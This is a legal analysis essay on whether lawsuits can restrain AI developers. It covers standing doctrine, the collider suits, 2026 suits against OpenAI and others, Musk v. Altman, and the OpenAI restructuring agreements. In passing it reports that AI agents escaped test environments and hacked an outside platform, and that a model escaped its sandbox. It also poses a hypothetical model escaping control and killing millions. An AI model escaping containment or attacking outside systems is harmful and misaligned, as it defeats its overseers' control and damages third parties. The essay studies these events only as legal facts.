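In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy. The law professor Douglas NeJaime argues in *Winning Through Losing* (Balkinization, 2011) that gay rights groups used the defeat to raise money and recruit members. At least 21 new state advocacy organizations formed before the Court overruled *Bowers* in 2003. Eleven states decriminalized sodomy in that period, eight of them through their courts.

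So the activists mostly recovered by winning in other courts, which they could do because *Bowers* settled only what the federal constitution required. NeJaime acknowledges that such alternatives matter and says researchers still need to work out when a loss helps. *The Upside of Losing*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, describes how a harsh ruling can also help by showing the public how badly the law treats someone and pushing legislators to change it.

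A loss can also do lasting damage. Dorf on Law's *When Do Rights Activists Win By Losing And When Do They* (2014) warns that bad precedent is hard to overturn, and *Bowers* stood for 17 years. NeJaime's evidence is a good reason to keep going after a defeat, but not to bring a case that will probably lose.

### Do courts cause backlash?

Winning in court may also provoke a backlash. In *How Brown Changed Race Relations*, Klarman (1994) argued that the main immediate effect of *Brown* was to harden white Southern resistance, which made the region's politics more extreme and its climate more violent. But he also thought that this eventually helped the civil rights movement, because the violence against protesters turned the rest of the country against segregation.

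Klarman later applied the idea to same-sex marriage in a 2012 book. *From the Courthouse to the Chalkboard* (Burke, 2013) reports that he wrote that state court rulings had "probably" advanced the cause while also provoking harmful backlashes. California offers a clear example of backlash, since voters there overturned a ruling for same-sex marriage in 2008.

The political scientist Thomas Keck replied in 2009 that the rulings did mobilize opponents, but that this was not their only or most prominent effect. He also found that the movement's other options were often poor. Early on, nearly every state that recognized same-sex marriage did so because of a court ruling, as a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out.

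Maine's legislature legalized same-sex marriage without a court order, and voters overturned the law in 2009 after a campaign much like California's. The American Prospect took this as evidence that opponents objected to same-sex marriage itself, whoever had legalized it. Two states can't settle the question, but the Maine vote weakens the argument that judges were to blame for the California vote.

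Court rulings don't always provoke a reaction. *Courts and the Politics of Backlash* (2009) recounts that California's supreme court struck down a ban on interracial marriage in 1948, decades before most Americans accepted such marriages, and hardly any politicians responded. The evidence that unpopular changes provoke opposition is better than the evidence that courts make that opposition worse. AI companies are more likely to react by lobbying for laws that limit the suits.

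### Newer research

Later studies reach less sweeping conclusions. In a 2011 book on the Supreme Court that Landsberg draws on, Matthew Hall found that courts have more power when they don't need other officials to carry out their decisions. Damages fit this finding well, since a court can seize a company's assets if the company refuses to pay. An order to evaluate models more thoroughly, however, depends on the company's own engineers to carry it out.

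Cummings (2018) compared older campaigns with recent ones on labor, immigration, gay rights and racial justice. Lawyers in the recent campaigns paid more attention to the communities they served and combined lawsuits with other tactics, much as Scheingold and McCann would advise. But they still tended to win in court and then face weak implementation, organized opposition and disputes within their own movements. His comparison wasn't systematic, but it suggests that better strategy doesn't remove the problems Rosenberg described.

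The political scientists Jeb Barnes and Thomas Burke compared lawsuits with other ways of compensating injured people. *Social Change Litigation as Just Another Political Tool*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, points out that legislatures also favor elites and focus on the most visible part of a problem. Rosenberg thinks such comparisons are irrelevant because if courts can't bring about reform, it makes no difference whether Congress can. That would follow if courts never succeeded, but if they occasionally do, a lawsuit with a 10% chance of success may still be worth bringing when a bill has a 1% chance.

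Research on technology litigation is at an earlier stage. Yu and Hutson's 2026 count shows what federal judges wrote about AI, but it doesn't measure whether companies changed anything afterwards. For now, the older research is the best guide to AI suits. It suggests eight questions to ask about a campaign in any industry. The first three are requirements in Rosenberg's theory, and the rest affect a campaign's chances.

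1. Has an appeals court already accepted a similar claim?
2. Do the executive and a substantial number of legislators support the change, and is public opposition weak?
3. Would ignoring the ruling cost the defendant more than complying? If not, can a market or willing officials deliver the change?
4. Can the court enforce the remedy by itself? If not, who will check compliance, and do they have the access and expertise to do it?
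5. Do the plaintiffs have enough money, lawyers and experts for several cases, including appeals?
6. Can at least one plaintiff afford to turn down a settlement in order to get a precedent?
7. Is there an organization outside the courtroom that will use the case to recruit, bargain or lobby?
8. If the suit fails, which other courts or legislatures could still grant what the plaintiffs want?

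## Suits over AI catastrophes that have not happened

In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. They lost, and a federal suit to prevent an AI catastrophe would face the same problem. The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court has based several tests on those words that are hard to pass before anyone has been hurt.

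Suppose a schoolteacher in Oregon sues to halt a frontier developer's next training run. Her expert estimates a 1% chance that the new model will escape the company's control and kill millions of people, quite possibly including her.

### How the federal tests apply to her

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. Conservationists had objected to American-funded projects abroad that threatened elephants and crocodiles. Two of them had visited the habitats and meant to return some day, but the Court held that without definite plans they had no imminent injury. The teacher's injury is concrete, since she fears dying, but she will struggle to show that it is imminent.

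*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) makes this harder. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The majority counted five things that would have to happen first, and held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The teacher's claim depends on about as many steps. The run has to produce a far more capable model, the model has to be dangerous, the company's tests have to miss the danger, the model has to get out, and all attempts to contain it have to fail. If each step had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. The Court conceded in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, but it has never said what percentage is substantial.

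In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court accepted that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can seek an injunction, which is all the teacher wants. It was stricter about damages. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other security threats. The Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses, because the other 6,332 had faced only a risk that someone would see the error.

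Causation is probably the easiest test for the plaintiff to meet, because she is suing the company that would train the model. Causation is harder to show if the feared disaster depends on someone else's crime, such as a terrorist using the model to design a pathogen.

She must also show that a court order would probably help, which lawyers call redressability. The developer will answer that its rivals, some of them in China, would train an equivalent model a few months later. These problems combined in a recent climate case. Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026) reports that young people challenged President Trump's executive orders promoting fossil fuels. The judges found that their injuries were too speculative to trace to the orders and that the court had no constitutional power to grant the relief they wanted. But the Ninth Circuit (2026)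 marked that decision as non-precedential, and an order against one private company would intrude less on the president's powers.

Federal courts also refuse to hear "generalized grievances", complaints that a plaintiff shares with every other citizen. This objection could apply to a suit over extinction, which would harm everyone, but it is weaker than it sounds. The Supreme Court uses it mainly against people whose only complaint is that the government is breaking the law. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court accepted that a concrete injury can support a suit even if a great many people suffer it.

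To decide whether a case is ripe, a judge asks whether the issues are fit for decision yet and how much the plaintiff would suffer by waiting. The model doesn't exist, so nobody can test it, which favors waiting. But if the expert is right, it may be too late for the judge to act by the time the evidence is available. Since courts often treat ripeness and imminence as the same question, the teacher would probably win or lose on both.

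The last test is the political question doctrine, under which courts leave a matter to Congress and the president if the Constitution assigns it to them or if judges have no workable standard for deciding it. OpenAI used this defense against Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar living in Hawaii who sued in 2025 to keep its products out of the state until it adopted better safeguards. He describes the case in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The defense seems overstated against a claim of negligence or defective design, which courts decide all the time, but it is stronger against a request that a judge decide how fast the whole industry may advance.

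So the teacher would most likely lose on imminence, and the next most likely reason is redressability. Even if a court found that she had standing, she might not get an order in time. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about navy sonar, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely. Harm that has a 1% chance of happening isn't likely in any ordinary sense, however bad it would be.

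### The best precedents for standing

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. American transport produced only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, but the five-justice majority held that a partial reduction in risk was enough to let the state sue. The majority also wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". This is a good answer to the argument that rivals would continue if one developer stopped, at least if stopping that developer would lower the total risk and not just move it to a less careful company.

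The teacher would find it harder to rely on the rest of *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Massachusetts owned coastline that rising seas had already damaged, Congress had given it a right to challenge the agency's decision, and the Court granted states "special solicitude" as plaintiffs. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in 2023 that lower courts not rely on special solicitude.

*NRDC v. EPA* (2006), from the federal appeals court in Washington, comes closer to accepting a bare probability. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, objected to exemptions for a pesticide that depletes the ozone layer. By the estimate of an industry group that had joined the case to defend the exemptions, they would give each person a lifetime risk of skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to get cancer because of the rule.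 The judges first dismissed the case for lack of standing, then changed their minds on rehearing. (The group lost anyway, on other grounds.)

The pesticide case depended on adding up separate risks, so a 1% risk from AI may help AI plaintiffs less than its size suggests, even though it is 2,000 times as large as 1 in 200,000. With 500,000 members, the expected number of cancers is 2.5, and the chance that at least one member gets cancer is about 92%. An AI system that might kill everyone poses a single risk that all the members share. If that risk were also 1 in 200,000, the expected number of deaths in the group would still be 2.5, but the chance that any member would die would be only 1 in 200,000. A court interested in expected harm would treat the two groups alike, but one that asked whether at least one member would probably be injured would accept only the pesticide group.

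The same appeals court soon became stricter. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge there and later the author of *TransUnion*, required plaintiffs to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after the increase. The consumer group Public Citizen had argued that a weak rule on tire-pressure monitors would lead to more crashes, but it failed to establish standing.

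AI plaintiffs have an unusual advantage in that the defendants agree with much of their case. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying there is about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". But that figure covers the whole future of AI, and a plaintiff trying to stop one training run needs to know how much risk that run adds. Some of the quotations are also weaker evidence than they seem. The nonprofits rely on a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI will probably lead to the end of the world but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Hunt, who quoted the same remark, admitted that Altman was probably joking.

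### The collider case and very small probabilities

The collider's opponents, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, argued that American agencies, which had helped pay for the machine, should have prepared an environmental impact statement. They didn't rely on an ordinary claim about dangerous activities. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii granted the government's motion to dismiss in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), and Wagner's appeal failed at the Ninth Circuit in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010).

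The appeals judges held that Wagner had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear is not an injury. They added that he would also have failed on causation and redressability, because CERN, the European organization that built the collider, owned and ran it, and the United States was only an observer on CERN's council. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) argued similarly, in a brief for a group of physicists that included two Nobel laureates, that a US withdrawal wouldn't have stopped the project because the United States paid only 10% of the cost.

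The teacher avoids the second problem by suing the developer itself. She also has better evidence, because AI has no natural experiment like the one physicists cited, in which cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying any planets. But she still has to deal with the holding on speculative fear.

European courts were no more willing to stop the collider. Tan, in a Michigan technology law journal, describes how a group around the German chemist Otto Rössler asked the European Court of Human Rights for an injunction. The court refused emergency measures in 2008. Germany's constitutional court rejected a separate complaint in 2010, holding that a plaintiff must explain coherently how a feared disaster would happen, no matter how large it would be.

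Several scholars think courts should give more weight to the size of the harm. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, multiplied the loss by its probability. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, so a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million from a particle accelerator would have an expected cost of $60 million a year. If courts used this method, a plaintiff could always win by imagining a bigger loss. If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, any probability above zero is enough, and a judge would have to stop almost everything.

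The probability may also be unreliable. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when experts report a tiny risk, most of the real risk may come from the chance that their reasoning is wrong. Suppose the estimated risk in a safety report is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

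*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, suggests that a judge could handle this without learning physics by examining the people giving the assurances. The judge can ask whether their careers or money depend on the answer, whether they have neglected contrary evidence, and whether their past assurances held up. This seems more useful than Posner's multiplication, and it suits AI well because developers have a large financial interest in their own safety findings and a growing record of incidents to compare with those findings. Jonathan Nash's *Standing and the Precautionary Principle* (2008) proposes that courts relax the standing test itself when a threatened harm is catastrophic and irreversible. Federal courts have not adopted this proposal, and *Clapper* went in the opposite direction.

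A judge may keep a jury from hearing testimony about human extinction from AI. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did so over the protest of Musk's lawyer, telling him that the witness could discuss "the risks I've found credible", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. But the trial was about OpenAI's promises to its donors, so she had good reason to keep the jury on that subject. Musk lost because he had sued too late, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

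### Ways around the federal tests

The constitutional limits on federal courts don't bind state courts, which set their own rules. California is an attractive choice. Its Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but the state's supreme court held in 2023 that a doctors' association met this test by diverting staff time to fight an insurer's policy. A year later, the US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view, holding that groups opposed to an abortion drug couldn't gain standing through their own spending.

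Most states let officials sue over a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or the use of a waterway. Private plaintiffs usually need an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Courts can stop a nuisance before it does any damage, as the Illinois Supreme Court did in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), when it ordered a company to close a chemical waste dump and remove the waste. The majority thought a future injury highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan wrote in a concurring opinion that a court should accept a lower probability if the possible harm is severe enough. This is the best judicial statement of the principle that a plaintiff suing over a future AI catastrophe would need, but it appears only in a concurrence, and the case concerned a landfill. Some courts have also become wary of extending nuisance law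 to products. Oklahoma's supreme court, for example, rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021.

Legislators could make these suits easier to bring by creating procedural duties. Under *Lujan*, someone living beside a proposed dam can demand the environmental study the law requires without proving that the study would stop the dam or that the dam will be finished soon. If Congress required an independent evaluation before large training runs and let affected people enforce it, a plaintiff could sue over a missing evaluation, which is much easier to prove than a coming disaster. She would still need a concrete interest of her own, because a procedural violation alone doesn't give anyone standing. Sancho and Wagner tried this route with an existing statute and failed, partly because the project belonged to someone else.

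A smaller incident can also give a plaintiff the injury needed for standing. According to the nonprofits' complaint, hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform. The platform, Hugging Face, could plausibly sue for its losses. An injunction covering future models would be harder to get because under *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a past injury isn't enough. The Supreme Court let a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop seek damages, but not an injunction, since he couldn't show that they would probably choke him again. A company that AI agents had attacked several times would have a better argument. It would also be a more credible plaintiff than the teacher, though it might care more about compensation than about stopping the next model.

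Donors and attorneys general can sometimes enforce a developer's charitable mission without showing that a catastrophe is near. Some foreign courts recognize duties to prevent future harm, as Dutch judges did when they ordered their government to cut emissions. A foreign court could more easily restrict a model's sale in its own country than stop a training run in Texas, because American courts have no general duty to enforce its orders.

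### What plaintiffs have filed

By December 2026, several suits had asked courts to stop or limit AI development because of harm it might cause. Ettinger's *OpenAI sued for kickstarting the robot apocalypse* describes an early suit in which a Florida woman asked a California court to shut down OpenAI's AI development over threats that included "slaughterbots", autonomous weapons that kill people. Hunt's federal suit sought only a pause until OpenAI met commitments it had once made, such as giving 20% of its computing power to safety research. He alleged defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance. Neither suit stopped OpenAI from developing new models.

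Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has a much stronger position, because a state can sue in its own courts to protect the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists public nuisance among the claims in his June complaint. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, as Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. Later that month Uthmeier asked the state judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. As Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports, he cited the escaped agents and argued that OpenAI's leaders had themselves asked the government "to tie them to the mast". (Iowa's consumer protection suit also has a count over autonomous agents.)

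Uthmeier's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI had paused training its most capable models before the motion was filed, so the motion can't have caused the pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused this training in August after a model escaped its sandbox. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) reported that it announced a pause again in September, the week before the motion. The judge could give Florida part of what it wants, such as keeping children off ChatGPT, without ruling on new models.

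The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the most ambitious suit on November 12, 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the nonprofits want to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on that date, and to ban AI systems that conduct AI research autonomously. No ruling had emerged by early December.

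The plaintiffs' choices are well suited to the legal obstacles. They sued under the Unfair Competition Law, and ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other work, which California's supreme court accepted as an injury in 2023. Suing five developers together weakens the argument that a rival would take over if one stopped. Moving the case to federal court might not help the defendants much, because if the plaintiffs lack standing there, the judge would normally have to send it back to state court.

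The remedy is the weak point. California judges can decline to hear claims under this law that would require them to settle complex economic policy, a rule that resembles the political question doctrine. "More capable" is also hard to define precisely enough for a court to enforce, since a new model may be better at programming and worse at something else. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but the case for this injunction much harder to make. A judge who agreed with him could still grant a narrower order, such as requiring outside tests before a developer gives its agents access to the internet.

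The companies may also have trouble slowing down together voluntarily. Bot Mutiny mentions another suit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

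## Enforcing a developer's charitable or public-benefit mission

A suit over a charity's mission avoids most of the problems that the Oregon teacher would face, because the plaintiff only has to show that the people running the charity are using its property for another purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its later move toward profit exposed it to this kind of claim, which nobody could bring against Google or Meta. However, very few people have the right to bring such a claim.

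### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

Shareholders can sue managers who loot a business, but a charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are usually too many or too vaguely defined to sue. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If any beneficiary could sue, a charity might spend much of its money on lawyers. States therefore traditionally relied on the attorney general, and many also let a charity's own trustees and directors sue.

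California lets more people sue to enforce a charitable trust than most states do. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, traced this to *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964). Before *Holt*, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In that case, some trustees of an osteopathic college sued their fellow trustees, who wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school. The state supreme court let the suit proceed because it saw no reason to stop people with a "special interest" in a charity from helping the attorney general. OpenAI's situation was similar, except that none of its directors sued.

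The Restatements of Trusts, summaries of the law that courts often follow, used to exclude donors from enforcing a charitable trust unless they had some other special interest in it. In *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), however, a California appeals court let the donor behind a professorship in heart and chest surgery sue over a complaint that the university had not hired anyone qualified to fill it. Section 94 of the Restatement (Third), from 2012, lists donors who create a charitable trust among those who may enforce it, along with attorneys general, trustees and anyone else with a special interest.

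Donors must still have created a trust to sue. Someone who gives money for a hospital's general purposes has made a gift and can't sue over how the hospital spends it, while someone who gives money for medical research may have created a trust. Most of Musk's claim depended on this distinction.

### Musk v. Altman before trial

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for rent. He left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. It moved substantially all its intellectual property and all its employees to the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and far more later.

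Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. That November, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*, he learned that OpenAI was exploring a new structure that would allegedly weaken the nonprofit further, and he asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to block it while the case went on. She refused in March 2025 because he hadn't shown that he would probably win, and she called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust. The Hill reported that she offered to hold a trial as early as that fall because of the public interest at stake.

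The judge also dismissed several of Musk's claims but kept the one about the trust. Musk was no longer a director, so he couldn't sue on the nonprofit's behalf in that role. He needed his own interest in OpenAI's assets, and his donations were the obvious basis for one.

OpenAI answered that Musk no longer owned the donations by the time they arrived. He had given first through YC.org, a charity that collected money for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction, gives up ownership of the money, and then advises the fund where to send it. In a 2022 case about the fees on a donor-advised fund, the Ninth Circuit had held that the donor lacked standing.

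On January 15, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could sue even though his gifts had gone through intermediaries. The donor in the earlier case had complained about the fund, while Musk was complaining about the charity that ultimately received the money. No one could identify a time when an intermediary had failed to pass on his gifts as directed. She added that a contrary rule would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce, which is plausible given how many wealthy people give through intermediaries. Future donors can cite her ruling, but other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's decision, and California's own courts could read their state's law differently.

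The judge left for trial the question of whether Musk's donations had created a trust. Musk said he gave the money on two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it keep its technology open source. OpenAI said he gave it for general purposes. The judge cited Musk's deposition as evidence of the conditions, whereas the donor in *L.B. Research* had written into the gift what would happen if UCLA broke its terms. A donor who wants to be able to enforce a developer's mission should also put the consequences of a breach in the terms of the gift.

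### What discovery exposed

The most damaging documents were the private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In November 2017, after he and Sam Altman assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, he wrote that if they switched to a for-profit structure three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk. A few months later Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

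Other records show that investors in the "capped-profit" subsidiary could collect more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the rest, so the cap was not much of a limit. They also show that in February 2022 OpenAI shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft, partly intended to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

The documents were awkward for Musk as well. In early 2018 he had proposed that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla, and use it as a "cash cow". That August, Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary, and Musk did not reply. In September 2020 Musk posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The post supported his complaint about what OpenAI had become, but it also suggested he had known about the change for nearly four years before he sued.

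### The trial and the appeal

Musk had dropped his fraud claims by the time of the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that his case focused on breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense). He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach its duties. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

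On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot. The American Bazaar lists a separate cutoff for each of the three counts, running from August 2021 to August 2022. A claim was out of time if the harm happened before its cutoff.

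According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing. So nobody decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke any such trust's terms, or whether a court could make a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars become a charity again. No appeals court has reviewed the ruling that Musk had standing.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and no decision had emerged by early December. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when Musk knew or should have known about OpenAI's plans. Even a successful appeal would probably lead only to another trial. In July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust claims and any others without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Swift and Wilts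 (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that those claims might now go forward, although the judge has seemed skeptical. They concern competition, and winning them wouldn't restore the nonprofit.

Musk was in many ways the ideal plaintiff for setting a precedent, since he could pay for as many lawyers as he wanted and had no need to settle. He lost because a charity can change its purpose gradually. A donor has little evidence at the first sign of trouble and may miss the deadline to sue while waiting for proof. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charitable trust claim, which makes him much better placed to deal with a slow conversion.

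### What California and Delaware obtained

The two attorneys general with authority over OpenAI never sued it over the restructuring. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had authority because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and California's Rob Bonta had it because OpenAI holds its charitable assets in his state. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In May 2025, after pressure from both offices, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

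Jennings announced on October 28, 2025 that she would not object to the revised plan. The agreement with Bonta, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is dated October 27. The main terms overlap, but only California's version includes the 21-day notice and the regular meetings.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | This lasts only while it keeps a special class of shares, which its board may give up |
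| Mission | The company has the nonprofit's mission and needs the nonprofit's written approval to change it | Most of the nonprofit's directors may also sit on the company's board |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The directors judge what the mission requires |
| Releases | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, even if it passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | The committee need not use this power |
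| Independence | The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings, and within a year at least one other director serves only the nonprofit | Two independent directors may not be a majority |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker appointment rights or a move out of state | California gets no veto |
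| Oversight | Senior managers make themselves available to California officials every quarter, and the company reports publicly on its mission every year | The agreement sets no penalty for an uninformative report |

The safety terms specify who makes decisions, but not how much testing is enough. The agreements are a large improvement on OpenAI's original plan, but they mostly preserve powers that existed under its 2024 structure. Before the restructuring, the committee could already halt releases, and the nonprofit already controlled the business. In exchange, OpenAI could offer investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

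California's agreement with OpenAI is a contract, not a consent judgment, so if OpenAI broke a promise, the state would first have to sue in San Francisco Superior Court and win an order. Users and employees probably couldn't sue, because the terms apply only to the state and OpenAI. Still, Attorney General Rob Bonta kept some useful powers. Neither side can end the agreement alone, the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study a proposed change, and Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information.

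Twenty-one days' notice gives the state enough time to ask a judge for a temporary order, though little time to assess a change of control at one of the world's most valuable companies. The 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete. Without the notice, the state might learn of a change only after it had happened, when judges are more reluctant to intervene.

### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI had strong reasons to reach a deal with the attorneys general. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made half of a $40 billion investment conditional on OpenAI's restructuring, and either attorney general could have delayed that restructuring by suing. The attorneys general could therefore get concessions without winning a case or even filing one.

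Campaigners gave them arguments and some political cover. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to intervene. OpenAI announced its change of plan early the next month and said it had listened to civic leaders as well as to the two attorneys general. It took the petition seriously enough to send Bonta's office a detailed reply on May 15, in which OpenAI (2025) noted that some of the petition's legal arguments were the same as Musk's. (It later subpoenaed several of its critics in Musk's case.)

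The timing suggests the campaigns helped, but Jennings had started her review six months before the petition. Her office's account credits the two attorneys general and doesn't mention campaigners, though public officials rarely share credit. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign Not For Private Gain, counts 20 concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. A campaign has reasons to present the outcome as a success, but this one's praise is more believable because it still objects to the new structure.

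Musk's contribution is harder to measure. He sued two months before Jennings began her review, and the March 2025 ruling left open a real possibility that a court would later undo whatever OpenAI did. That must have made it riskier for OpenAI to abandon the nonprofit's control. But Brockman's notes emerged only in January 2026, too late to influence the agreements. Without Musk, both states would still have had the same legal powers and most of the same arguments, so he probably strengthened their position without being essential to it.

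Bonta declined to join Musk's suit in the spring of 2025 because his office did not see how it served the public interest. Musk ran xAI, a competitor, and that February he had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's controlling interest in OpenAI. Joining him would have meant backing a rival who wanted the assets for himself and giving up some control over any settlement. By negotiating separately, Bonta could also accept a for-profit OpenAI under nonprofit control, which Musk opposed.

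Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, criticized the result as "a hastily arranged deal" that could not excuse unlawful conduct. California's agreement didn't stop Musk, since it expressly leaves other lawsuits unaffected. If Musk had won at trial, Gonzalez Rogers could have considered undoing a restructuring that two states had accepted.

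### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it was never a charity. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors owe no duty to the affected people or the intended beneficiaries, so only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 sets a minimum holding for doing so.

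In a private company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Several shareholders can combine their holdings to qualify, as Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020) explains. For a company worth $500 billion:

| | Minimum holding | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
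| Before listing | $10 billion | 2% |
| After listing | $2 million | 0.0004% |

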